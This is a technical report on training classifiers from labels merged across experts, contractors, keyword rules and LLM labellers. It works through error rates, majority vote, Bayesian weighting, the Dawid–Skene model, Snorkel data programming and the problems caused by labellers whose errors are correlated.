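# Training classifiers on merged labels from human and automated labellers

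## Labels from several sources and the errors they carry

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, scans into normal and abnormal, or chatbot requests into harmful and harmless. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect example items, label each with its category, and fit a statistical model that predicts the label from the item's content. The classifier can then sort unlabelled items. Its quality depends heavily on the labels, and it needs many of them. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of labelled examples that deep learning usually needs at tens of thousands to millions.

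Few projects can pay experts to label that many items, so most combine labels from several sources. A content-moderation team might have a policy specialist label a few hundred posts, pay contractors to label several thousand more, write keyword rules for the obvious cases, and use a large language model (LLM) to label the rest. In this report, a "labeller" is any person, rule or AI model that assigns labels.

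### What each labeller costs and gets wrong

Experts usually give the best labels, but their time is the scarcest. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had experts, students, crowdworkers and an LLM label the opinions in German restaurant reviews, then trained the same classifiers on each set of labels. On the harder version of the task, where labellers also had to mark the exact words an opinion was about, a fine-tuned language model scored 71.5 out of 100 with expert labels, 69.3 with student labels, 66.2 with LLM labels and 65.5 with crowd labels. On the easier version, the four scores were within about 1.5 points of each other. Experts also make mistakes, which Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, list among the ordinary causes of wrong labels, along with poor data, subjective categories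 and data-entry errors.

Contractors cost less per label, though the advertised price can understate the real cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some of the work, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost $68.75. Contractors' errors typically come from carelessness or misread instructions. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, found that crowdworkers hired without screening often ticked every box or none. Two students in the restaurant study marked "neutral" for every topic a sentence did not mention, when they should have left it blank.

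A rule takes an expert some time to write and almost no computation to run. One rule from Ratner and colleagues checks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease in a medical text, and labels the pair as a harmful side effect if the chemical comes first. Such rules tend to be precise but cover few items. They also repeat their mistakes. This one can apply the side-effect label every time a sentence denies that a drug causes a disease.

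Labels from AI models can cost far less than labels from people, but the gap depends on the model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Crowdworkers cost 8.3 cents per label and GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent, at late-2025 prices. Donhauser and colleagues estimated that labelling an example cost a quarter of a cent with a model on their own hardware and 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, which was close to what they paid for three crowd labels.

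The errors of AI labellers are harder to notice because they are so regular. In the restaurant study, the LLM labelled each sentence five times, and agreement among its labels was 97 out of 100 on the easier task, compared with 87 between two experts on a separate set of sentences. Yet its labels did not train better classifiers than the students' labels did. Changing the model or the wording can also change the labels considerably. The four LLM set-ups that Hakimi and colleagues compared flagged between 21.8% and 32.0% of the same pool of comments. The lowest and highest figures came from different models, but rewording the question lowered GPT-5.2's figure from 30.2% to 21.8%. All four set-ups flagged comments about border control far more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) concludes that a researcher who picks an LLM to label data is also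 picking a particular profile of errors.

### Two error rates and a table

When the task is to label items as harmful or harmless, two numbers describe a labeller's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that the labeller flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of truly harmless items that it flags. Both are calculated from a confusion matrix, a table that counts items by their true and assigned categories. Its four cells are harmful items flagged, harmful items missed, harmless items flagged and harmless items passed. Filling in the table requires a reference for the true categories, which in practice is a set of expert labels.

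A single summary figure can hide a labeller's sensitivity and false-positive rate. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three open 7-billion-parameter models on tweets. Zephyr rarely flagged tweets as offensive, with a sensitivity of 27% and a false-positive rate of 3%. On hate speech, Mistral had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 60%. Zephyr missed about 68 of 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of 285 harmless ones. These errors cancelled, so it labelled exactly 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, which matched the true share, and a researcher who checked only that total would have seen no problem. These models are well behind current ones, so their rates may not carry over to stronger labellers, but errors could cancel in this way with any labeller, human or automated.

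Some labellers also abstain, which means that they give no label. The "causes" rule abstains on every sentence that lacks the word, and a contractor may have a button for "unsure". An abstention is different from a "harmless" label. If a keyword rule covers 3% of posts and a developer counts its abstentions on the other 97% as "harmless" labels, the rule will appear to have missed nearly every harmful post. Developers therefore need to know an abstaining labeller's coverage, the share of items it labels, as well as its two error rates.

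### Three kinds of label noise

"Label noise" is the general term for wrong labels in a data set. What matters for the methods that come later is what the chance of a wrong label depends on. Following *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), write x for an item's content and define two noise rates:

- ρ₊(x) = the probability that the label is "harmless" when the item is truly harmful
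- ρ₋(x) = the probability that the label is "harmful" when the item is truly harmless

Uniform noise, also known as symmetric noise, is the simplest case. Both rates equal the same constant, as if someone had flipped 5% of the labels at random. Data-entry mistakes come close to this pattern.

With class-dependent noise, the error rates ρ₊ and ρ₋ differ, but each is the same for every item in its class. The rate ρ₊ is one minus the sensitivity, and ρ₋ is the false-positive rate. A contractor who flags whatever looks doubtful has a low ρ₊ and a high ρ₋.

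Under item-dependent noise, both error rates can vary with the item x. Hard items get more wrong labels than easy ones, and particular topics or phrasings can cause errors in particular labellers, as border control did with the LLMs. This is the most realistic of the three kinds of noise and the hardest to handle, because no single pair of rates describes the labeller. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion* requires only that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) stay below 1 for every item. If the sum is 1, the labeller flags harmful and harmless items of that kind equally often, so its label carries no information about whether they are harmful.

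Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created label noise that depends on the item. They blurred, distorted or otherwise degraded images and table entries, then had a pool of classifiers label the result. For example, adding specks to a handwritten 5 gradually closes its gaps until it looks like an 8, so the wrong label has a traceable cause. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on some of these data sets in ways they did not when unreliable labellers produced a similar amount of noise. The share of wrong labels is therefore not enough to predict how well a method will work.

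### Error and honest disagreement

All of this assumes that each item has a true label, but some items have no obvious one. Hakimi and colleagues give the example of a comment saying that we take people as they are and not as they should be, followed by an emoji that signals sarcasm and the word *Leitkultur*, a loaded German term for a dominant culture to which immigrants should adapt. The writer may be mocking either tolerance or the demand to assimilate, so two careful labellers could disagree without either making a mistake.

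*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines a label as an error when it has an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface. Variation that comes from an ambiguous item or from differing values is not an error, and averaging it away discards information. The paper reports that in two data sets of human preferences between chatbot answers, labellers disagreed on over 30% of examples, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

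Telling labelling errors apart from genuine disagreement takes extra work. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), labellers explained each label they gave and later judged whether the explanations were valid. A label that its own labeller rejects on review is probably an error, while one the labeller still accepts is a plausible reading even if others chose differently. Comparing easy and contested items also provides evidence, with less work. An expert who relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, but on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

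Badly posed questions also cause some disagreement. In an early pilot, the TikTok labellers answered one broad question about hostility and agreed little better than chance (0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then replaced it with two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement on a similar scale was then 0.49 in a later pilot of 200 comments and 0.43 on the comments that three people labelled in the main round. This is only moderate agreement, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement came from the comments themselves.

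### What "weak supervision" means

Researchers use "weak supervision" to mean training on labels they know are noisy, partial or from a less reliable source. The term has at least three common uses, which are easy to confuse.

Weak supervision in the Snorkel tradition means combining labels from many cheap, noisy sources, such as rules, crowdworkers, existing databases and old classifiers. Other writing uses the term for training on a small set of good labels plus a large set of unlabelled items, which is more specifically called semi-supervised learning. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* covers both, calling the first "inaccurate" supervision and the second "incomplete", and adds "inexact" supervision, where a label applies to a group of items rather than to each one. It also warns that adding weakly supervised data can make a classifier worse, which is unusual in ordinary supervised learning.

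More recently, AI safety researchers have trained a stronger model on labels from a weaker model or a person. They hope for weak-to-strong generalization, in which the stronger model becomes more accurate than the labels it learned from.

This last use belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems when reliable human judgement is scarce, expensive or insufficient. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) stressed making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) stressed supervising systems that may outperform people at the task.

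### From votes to a tested classifier

The work usually has four steps, whatever the labellers are: voting, merging, training and testing. Ratner and colleagues divide the work in Snorkel into three main stages: writing the labelling rules, modelling how reliable the rules' votes are, and training the classifier. They keep a separate labelled set for testing.

1. Each labeller votes on the items or abstains. The result is a table with one row per item and one column per labeller.
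2. A merging step turns each row into a single merged label. This can be a fixed rule, such as taking the majority, or a label model, which estimates how reliable each labeller is and weights its votes accordingly. A merged label may be a plain "harmful" or a probability such as 0.8.
3. A classifier trains on the items and their merged labels. It sees the content of each item, so it can pick up patterns that no rule mentions and can sort items on which every labeller abstained.
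4. The developer tests the classifier on a separate set of items with trusted labels, which must play no part in training.

A lot can go wrong when merging labels from several sources. Ratner and colleagues describe two sources, one that labels a few items accurately and one that labels many items poorly. Where the two conflict, an unweighted majority vote produces only ties. Using the accurate source's labels where they exist and the poor source's labels elsewhere gives 60.3% accuracy in their example, barely better than the poor source alone. To fix this, they give labels from the accurate source more weight when training the classifier.

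### A running example

In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 items are truly harmful and 9,500 are harmless. An expert, a contractor and an LLM each vote on every item. The expert flags 90% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones, the contractor 75% and 5%, and the LLM 85% and 10%. The noise is class-dependent by design, meaning that each labeller's error rate differs between harmful and harmless items.

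The example also assumes that errors are independent given the truth. Among harmless items, for instance, the expert is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the contractor does. Both would then flag 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of the harmless items, which is nine or ten of the 9,500. Real labellers' errors are often correlated, meaning that they mislabel the same items more often than this, so independence is an optimistic assumption.

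| Labeller | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 450 | 50 | 190 | 9,310 | 70% |
| Contractor | 375 | 125 | 475 | 9,025 | 44% |
| Model labeller | 425 | 75 | 950 | 8,550 | 31% |

The model labeller finds only 25 fewer harmful items than the expert, but it raises 760 more false flags. It labels 90% of harmless items correctly, yet more than two-thirds of the items it flags as harmful are harmless. This happens because there are 19 harmless items for every harmful one, so an extra percentage point on the false-positive rate adds 95 false flags, while an extra point of sensitivity adds 5 correct ones. The contractor's sensitivity is 75%, so its false flags outnumber its correct ones once its false-positive rate passes 75% ÷ 19, or about 4%.

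Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a labeller when only 5% of the items should be flagged. A labeller that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of the items, ahead of the contractor at 94% and the model labeller at just under 90%.

Error rates measured on a more balanced test set can mislead for the same reason. In Kotte's hate-speech data, 43% of the tweets were hateful. On a set with that mix, 87% of the model labeller's flags would be correct, compared with 31% here, even with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

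## Estimating each labeller's reliability and merging the votes

### Majority vote

The simplest merging rule is majority vote, which gives each item the label that most of its labellers chose. For a "harmful" label, it requires more agreement than the any-flag rule, where one flag is enough, and less than the unanimity rule, where every labeller must agree.

In the running example, majority vote labels an item harmful when at least two of the three labellers flag it. All three flag 57.4% of the harmful items. Another 10.1% are flagged only by the expert and the contractor, 19.1% only by the expert and the model labeller, and 6.4% only by the contractor and the model labeller, for a total of 93%. The corresponding total for harmless items is 0.78%. Majority vote misses 35 of the 500 harmful items and wrongly flags 74 harmless ones, so it makes 109 mistakes, compared with 240 for the expert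 alone.

Majority vote does not always beat its best member, though. Take three labellers with independent errors and accuracies a, b and c, where a is the highest. Majority vote and the best labeller give different answers only when the other two both disagree with the best one. Majority vote comes out ahead if those two are right in such cases more often than they are wrong:

(1 − a) × b × c > a × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

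Dividing through by (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) shows that the odds b/(1 − b) × c/(1 − c) must exceed a/(1 − a). A labeller who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9. Two other labellers at 80% have odds of 4 each, which multiply to 16, so majority vote is more accurate than the best labeller alone. At 70% each, their odds multiply to only 5.4, and majority vote is less accurate. It matches the best labeller when the other two are each right 75% of the time.

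In the running example, the test has to hold separately for harmful and harmless items. The contractor and the model labeller have combined odds of 17 on harmful items, compared with the expert's 9, and 171 on harmless items, compared with the expert's 49. Majority vote is therefore more accurate than the expert on both kinds of item.

### Weighing the votes

Majority vote counts every labeller equally and does not account for how rare harmful items are. Suppose the expert labels an item harmless, while the contractor and the model labeller label it harmful. The majority label is "harmful", and Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct.

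Before any votes are cast, the odds that an item is harmful are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each vote then multiplies the odds by the rate at which that labeller votes this way on harmful items, divided by the rate at which it does so on harmless ones.

- The expert passes 10% of harmful items and 98% of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.102.
- The contractor flags 75% and 5%, a ratio of 15.
- The model labeller flags 85% and 10%, a ratio of 8.5.

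The odds that the item is harmful are 1/19 × 0.102 × 15 × 8.5 = 0.685 to 1, which is a probability of 0.685 ÷ 1.685, or 41%. The item is more likely harmless than harmful, even though two of the three labellers voted harmful. The table below shows the same calculation for every combination of votes, with expected counts rounded to whole items.

| Who flags the item | Harmful items | Harmless items | Probability of "harmful" |
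|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 287 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Expert and contractor | 51 | 9 | 86% |
| Expert and model labeller | 96 | 18 | 84% |
| Contractor and model labeller | 32 | 47 | 41% |
| Expert only | 17 | 162 | 9% |
| Contractor only | 6 | 419 | 1.3% |
| Model labeller only | 11 | 884 | 1.2% |
| Nobody | 2 | 7,960 | 0.02% |

A developer who labels an item harmful whenever its probability exceeds 50% will disagree with majority vote only on the fourth row. This avoids about 47 false flags but misses 32 more harmful items, so total mistakes fall from 109 to roughly 95 while missed harmful items rise from 35 to 67. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a missed harmful item is compared with a false flag.

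The probability that the item is harmful is only 41%, despite the majority label of "harmful", in large part because harmful items are rare. If half the items were harmful, the same three votes would give a probability of 93%. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a more extreme case, in which a category covers 20% of items, two of three labellers choose it, and the probability that they are right is only 11%.

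Their paper also describes how poor labellers affect the result. Someone who flags 10% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones has a ratio of 1 and no effect. A biased labeller can still be useful. If a contractor flags far too much, each flag is weak evidence that an item is harmful, but each pass is strong evidence that it is harmless. Even a labeller who was always wrong would be perfectly informative if the developer knew it.

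### The Dawid–Skene model

These calculations need each labeller's error rates, and developers often have no expert labels to measure them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the rates from the votes alone. They were working on a medical problem in which several doctors had taken a history from the same patient, the histories differed, and nobody knew the true answer.

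The model has two sets of unknown numbers:

- πₖ = the share of items whose true category is k
- θⱼ(k, l) = the probability that labeller j assigns the label l to an item whose true category is k

With two categories, θⱼ(harmful, harmful) is labeller j's sensitivity and θⱼ(harmless, harmful) is its false-positive rate. Dawid and Skene assume that the labellers' votes on an item are independent once its true category is fixed. Writing yᵢⱼ for the label that labeller j gave to item i, the likelihood, meaning the probability of all the observed votes, is then

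L(π, θ) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The product on the right is the probability of one item's votes if its true category were k. The sum averages this probability over the possible categories, weighting each by how common it is, and the outer product multiplies the results for all items. If a labeller abstained on an item, that labeller's factor drops out of the item's product.

The aim is to find the π and θ that maximize L. Counting would be enough if the true categories were known, and Bayes' rule would give the categories if the error rates were known. Since neither is known, expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between estimating the categories and estimating π and θ.

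1. In the expectation step, hold π and θ fixed and calculate qᵢ(k), the probability that item i belongs to category k. This is πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), divided by the same expression summed over all categories. It is the calculation that gave 41% above.
2. In the maximization step, hold the probabilities fixed and treat them as fractional counts. The new πₖ is the average of qᵢ(k) over all items. The new θⱼ(k, l) is the sum of qᵢ(k) over the items that labeller j labelled l, divided by the sum over all the items it labelled.

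Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". No round can lower the likelihood, and the developer stops when the estimates no longer change.

In the running example, the first guess at the truth is the majority vote, which marks 539 items as harmful. The expert flagged 461 of these, so the expert's first estimated sensitivity is 85%, compared with 89% for the model labeller. The expert looks worse at this point because every item on which the other two outvoted the expert counts as the expert's mistake. But the expert also has the lowest estimated false-positive rate, 1.9%, because the expert rarely flagged an item that nobody else did.

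Applying Bayes' rule with these first estimates gives the disputed item, which the expert labelled negative and the other two labelled positive, a 58% probability of being positive. The item now counts as 0.58 of a miss by the expert instead of a full miss, so the expert's estimated sensitivity rises to 86%. The next two rounds lower the item's probability to 51% and then 48%. When the votes occur in exactly the expected proportions, the estimates eventually settle at the true values, which are 90% for the expert's sensitivity and 41% for the disputed item's probability.

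Each labeller's reliability can be estimated without any known answers because the votes contain enough information. Three labellers produce eight possible combinations of votes. The shares of items showing each combination must sum to 1, so only seven are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and the share of harmful items.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on word meanings. They collected labels from up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence for 45 words that trained annotators had already labelled, often with poor agreement. For most sentences, the model gave one meaning a high probability, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. However, the model calculates these probabilities by assuming that labellers make errors independently, so they are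 only as reliable as that assumption.

### When the estimates go wrong

Two labellers can produce only four combinations of votes, which give three independent measurements for five unknowns. Many different sets of error rates therefore fit the data equally well, and labelling more items will not help. The developer needs a third labeller, some expert labels or an outside assumption about one of the rates.

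Even with enough labellers, a rare category may supply too few examples to estimate their error rates well. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that EM often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are implausible for any real labeller. They also distort the merged labels. If a labeller's estimated false-positive rate is 0, a single flag from that labeller sets the item's estimated probability of being harmful to 1, whatever the others say.

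They address this with a prior, which pulls the estimates towards reasonable values. Their software's default prior acts roughly like eight earlier votes in each category, 60% of them correct. It would hardly matter with the 500 harmful items in the running example. In a pilot of 200 items with about ten harmful ones, it would carry nearly as much weight as the votes on those ten.

Estimation can also reach the wrong solution because swapping the names of the two categories throughout leaves the likelihood unchanged. In the swapped solution to the running example, 95% of items are harmful, and the expert flags 2% of them and 90% of the harmless ones. *Data Programming Using Continuous and Quality-Guided Labeling Functions* (Chatterjee, Ramakrishnan and Sarawagi, 2020) gives a case where every labeller is perfect and two solutions fit equally well, one with 100% accuracy and the other with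 0%. Starting from majority vote, or using a prior under which labellers are better than chance, usually avoids the wrong solution.

Training can fail even from good starting values. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a case where every item triggers some rule for category 1, and only true members of category 2 also trigger rules for category 2. If one category is much larger than the other, training can end with both groups of rules counting as evidence for the same category. In their experiments, scores rose and fell unpredictably during training, and without labelled data a developer cannot tell when to stop.

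They made the training more stable by having the person who wrote each rule guess how often it would be right. Even a guess of 90% for every rule raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.34 to 0.45 on a spam data set. It made no difference on a data set of chemicals and diseases.

The Dawid–Skene model also gives a labeller the same error rates on every item in a category, though some items are harder than others. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) finds that the model therefore fails to reproduce the patterns in real sets of ratings, and adds terms for how difficult and how guessable each item is. Hard items also violate the independence assumption, since several labellers get them wrong at once.

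### Data programming

Ratner and colleagues applied the same approach to rules and called it data programming. A developer writes labelling functions, short pieces of code that take an item and return a label or abstain. A function can search for a phrase, look something up in a database, call an old classifier or pass on one crowdworker's votes. Ratner and colleagues used 33 functions to find side effects in medical abstracts.

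In the Snorkel software, the label model has two parameters for each labelling function, one for how often it votes and one for how often its votes are right. The developer can add parameters for pairs of functions that tend to vote alike. As in the Dawid–Skene model, the software finds the parameter values that make the observed votes most probable, summing over the unknown true labels. The classifier then trains separately on the resulting label probabilities, whereas other methods estimate the labellers' reliability and train the classifier together.

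In the medical task, none of the 33 functions voted on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". A neural network trained on the merged labels still identified magnesium as the cause, because it had learned from the wording of other sentences.

In Snorkel's basic model, how often a function votes does not depend on the item's true category. This assumption is wrong for a keyword rule that can only vote "harmful" or abstain, since the rule should abstain less often on harmful items. An abstention is therefore weak evidence that the item is harmless, which the basic model does not use.

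### Recovering accuracies from agreement

In the simplest setting, a developer can work out the accuracies directly. Suppose three labellers vote +1 or −1 on every item, with independent errors, and each is equally likely to be wrong on either kind of item. Let Y be the true label, also +1 or −1, and let λⱼ be labeller j's vote. The product λⱼY is +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong, so for a labeller with accuracy aⱼ its average is

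E[λⱼY] = aⱼ − (1 − aⱼ) = 2aⱼ − 1

Nobody can observe this average, because Y is unknown. But Y × Y is always 1, so the product of two labellers' votes, λ₁λ₂, equals (λ₁Y)(λ₂Y). Since the errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[λ₁λ₂] = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The left-hand side can be computed without true labels, because it is the share of items on which the two labellers agree minus the share on which they disagree. If three labellers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their values of 2a − 1 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the pairwise averages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. These averages correspond to agreement on 74%, 66% and 62% of items.

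To go backwards, multiply the two averages that involve the first labeller and divide by the one that does not:

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so a₁ = 0.9. The same steps give a₂ = 0.8 from 0.48 × 0.24 ÷ 0.32 = 0.36, and a₃ = 0.7 from 0.32 × 0.24 ÷ 0.48 = 0.16.

The square root could also be negative, which gives the swapped solution again. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce exactly the same agreement, so to rule them out we have to assume that labellers are mostly right. The division also makes the method unreliable on small samples. With 100 items, an average of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.1. If it came out at 0.14, the first labeller's estimated accuracy would be 102%. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

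The labellers in the running example do not make symmetric errors, but the formula still recovers their overall accuracy almost exactly: 97.6% for the expert, 94.1% for the contractor and 89.8% for the model labeller. However, merging votes with a single accuracy for each labeller counts the contractor's "harmful" and "harmless" votes as equally strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 16 either way. The contractor misses a quarter of harmful items, so their harmless votes should have a ratio of only 3.8. The expert's harmless votes are overrated in the same way, and the estimated probability that the disputed item is harmful falls from 41% to 15%. Separate error rates for each category are therefore worth estimating when one category is rare. Chatterjee and colleagues found that giving each labelling function a separate parameter for each category raised the F1 score of Snorkel's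 labels from 0.41 to 0.48 on one data set and from 0.70 to 0.81 on another, but did not change it on two others.

### How much a label model gains over majority vote

A label model can only change the majority label where labellers disagree, and often it doesn't change it even then. With balanced categories, the best weight for a labeller with accuracy a is the logarithm of a/(1 − a). Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker labellers together slightly outweigh the best one, so the weighted vote agrees with the majority on every item. The weights only affect the probability of the merged label, which is 99% when all three labellers agree and 51% when the two weaker ones disagree with the best one.

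Ratner and colleagues use the average number of votes per item to predict when weighting will help. If most items have at most one vote, labellers rarely conflict, so weighting can change little. They prove that the expected gain in accuracy cannot exceed d² × a(1 − a), where d is the average number of votes per item and a is the average accuracy. With 0.2 votes per item and 75% accuracy, that is under one percentage point. When items have many votes and the average labeller is better than chance, majority vote is already close to the best possible, and the gain from weighting shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. Weighting should help most when the number of votes per item is between these extremes.

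On five of their own tasks, which averaged 1.2 to 2.3 votes per item, the label model was more accurate than majority vote by 7.0 percentage points on radiology reports, 4.9 on chemicals and diseases, 4.4 on married couples in the news, 2.8 on health records and 0.1 on chemical reactions. The last two tasks had the same average number of votes but gains of 2.8 and 0.1 points, so that average alone is only a rough guide to how much the label model improves on majority vote.

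The tasks rank differently by how much the final classifier improved. Using the label model instead of an unweighted average of the votes raised the classifier's F1 score by 5.5 points on chemical reactions, where the labels had barely improved, and by 0.5 on health records. A plausible reason is that the classifier learns from the probabilities, which can become more informative even when few of them cross 50% and change an item's label.

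Later comparisons by other researchers gave less uniform results. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for labels merged by majority vote and by Snorkel's label model. The first five rows come from Chatterjee and colleagues. The last three come from *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which also multiplies the score by the share of items that received a label.

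| Data set | Majority vote | Snorkel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news text | 17 | 41 | +24 |
| Chemicals and diseases | 53 | 66 | +13 |
| Spam text messages | 23 | 34 | +11 |
| Iris flowers | 84 | 87 | +3 |
| Radar signals (Ionosphere) | 79 | 70 | −9 |
| Financial comments | 59.5 | 63.8 | +4.3 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (Massive) | 77.8 | 77.3 | −0.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 83.2 | 82.9 | −0.3 |

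Lam and colleagues also ran the Dawid–Skene model, which did best on the financial comments (64.1) but scored lower than majority vote on the other two sets. FlyingSquid, a label model that solves three-way equations like those in the previous section, scored lower than majority vote on all three. On the voice-assistant requests, a classifier trained on FlyingSquid's labels scored 49.0, compared with 61.8 with majority vote.

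The small differences in the last two rows fit the theory. Lam and colleagues had up to 60 functions for each data set and had already discarded the weaker ones, which left many votes of fairly similar quality. A label model helps more when there are few votes and the labellers differ widely in quality. It can also make results worse, as it did on the radar signals, so it is worth running majority vote as a baseline every time and using a few hundred expert labels to choose between the two.

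### Labelling functions written by AI models

Writing the labelling functions used to take the most work. For *DALL*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five researchers and engineers about existing tools, and one complained of having to inspect samples and write code over and over. They then built a system in which users define a function by filling in a structured form instead of programming. The software picks out items on which the functions disagree or the model is least confident, and an LLM analyses them, helps the user correct their labels, and suggests new functions or changes to old ones. They report that the system was at least as accurate as Snorkel, manual labelling software and direct labelling by an LLM, and took much less time. The LLM in that comparison was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so we can infer little about how the system compares with labelling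 by a current model.

Lam and colleagues automate more of the work with EXPONA, a system that gives GPT-4.1 a description of the task and a list of the labels and has it write keyword rules as short programs. Each rule can then label any number of items without another call to the LLM. EXPONA adds two other kinds of labelling function, both small classifiers trained on a labelled seed set, about 1.5% of the data. One uses word counts and the other uses a language model's numerical representation of the text. Both abstain when their confidence is low. The system then estimates every function's accuracy on the seed set, drops the weak ones, generates replacements and merges the votes with Snorkel.

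The mixture matters because keyword rules miss what people express indirectly. One restaurant review complained that a business had closed to the public while its storefront still advertised opening hours. The review contained no word like "terrible", and no rule from two earlier LLM-based systems covered it, but EXPONA's other functions correctly labelled it negative. The choice of LLM made less difference. On film reviews, label quality was 82.8 out of 100 when GPT-5 wrote the rules and 79.6 when Gemma3-4B, a small open model, wrote them.

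EXPONA matched or beat the earlier systems on all eleven data sets. A classifier trained only on the seed labels is a more demanding baseline, since a developer who has those labels could stop there. Against that baseline, the generated functions helped most where seed labels were scarcest. On YouTube comments, with 18 seed labels, EXPONA raised the final classifier's score from 71.3 to 87.0. The gain on spam messages was 1.4 points, and on medical abstracts, with 750 seed labels, both approaches scored 80.6.

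Automation also makes it easy to generate too many functions. On the voice-assistant requests, label quality was highest with 20 functions of each kind and lower with 40, although the larger set covered more items. Lam and colleagues attribute the decline to redundant functions, whose shared mistakes look like agreement.

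## Labellers that make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that labellers make errors independently. Labellers that share training data, instructions or a misleading source often break this assumption.

### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose the developer in the running example replaces the contractor with a second, identical copy of the model labeller, which casts the same vote as the first on every item. On one post, the expert votes harmless and both copies vote harmful. A label model that knows everyone's error rates but assumes independent errors multiplies the odds as before:

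1/19 × 0.102 × 8.5 × 8.5 = 0.388 to 1, a probability of 28%

But the second copy's vote was certain once the first had voted, so it should not change the odds at all:

1/19 × 0.102 × 8.5 = 0.046 to 1, a probability of 4.4%

Each extra copy makes the overestimate worse. With three copies, the model that assumes independence gives a 77% chance of harm, and with four it gives 97%, while the correct figure stays at 4.4%. Partial copying also removes most of a vote's value. If the second labeller copied the first on a random half of the items and voted independently on the rest, its flag would multiply the odds by only 1.7, raising the probability to 7%.

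Majority vote also does badly here. The two copies always outvote the expert, so the merged labels are the same as the model labeller's and contain 1,025 mistakes, compared with the expert's 240.

The 28% figure assumes that the developer knows the error rates. The result is worse if a Dawid–Skene model estimates them from these votes. The copies never disagree, so the likelihood is highest when their estimated error rates are zero. The model then estimates that 13.75% of items are harmful instead of 5%, that the expert catches 29% of them instead of 90%, and that the disputed post is certainly harmful.

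### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

The two copies count as one labeller, so the developer has only two labellers. More unlabelled items would not correct the estimates, because a perfect model labeller and a poor expert would produce every combination of votes in exactly the same proportions as labellers with the true error rates.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a similar result for repeated checks of a single label. Suppose reviewers who favour longer answers check a label that says the longer of two answers is better. Their approval could mean that the label is correct, or that it is wrong and the bias is active. If approval is equally likely under both explanations, further approvals don't help tell them apart. If the developer starts with a 60% chance that the label is correct and a 30% chance that the bias is active, the starting weights are 0.6 ×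 0.7 = 0.42 for "correct, no bias" and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for "wrong, biased". The probability that the label is correct then settles at 0.42 ÷ 0.54, or 78%, regardless of the number of reviews. A method that ignores the bias would instead become ever more certain of the label, even if it is wrong.

Something close to this happens in practice. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, a data set for testing AI judges against human preferences, Yang and colleagues found that follow-up judgements supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones, so asking again gave almost no information about whether the initial choice was correct. A later section covers a related limit on strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels.

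### What a few expert labels add

Even a few trusted labels can distinguish between explanations that are indistinguishable from the votes alone. In the example with two copies, both copies flag about 974 items that the expert passes. A panel of specialists reviewing 50 of these items would find all 50 harmful if the copies were perfect, but only about two under the true error rates.

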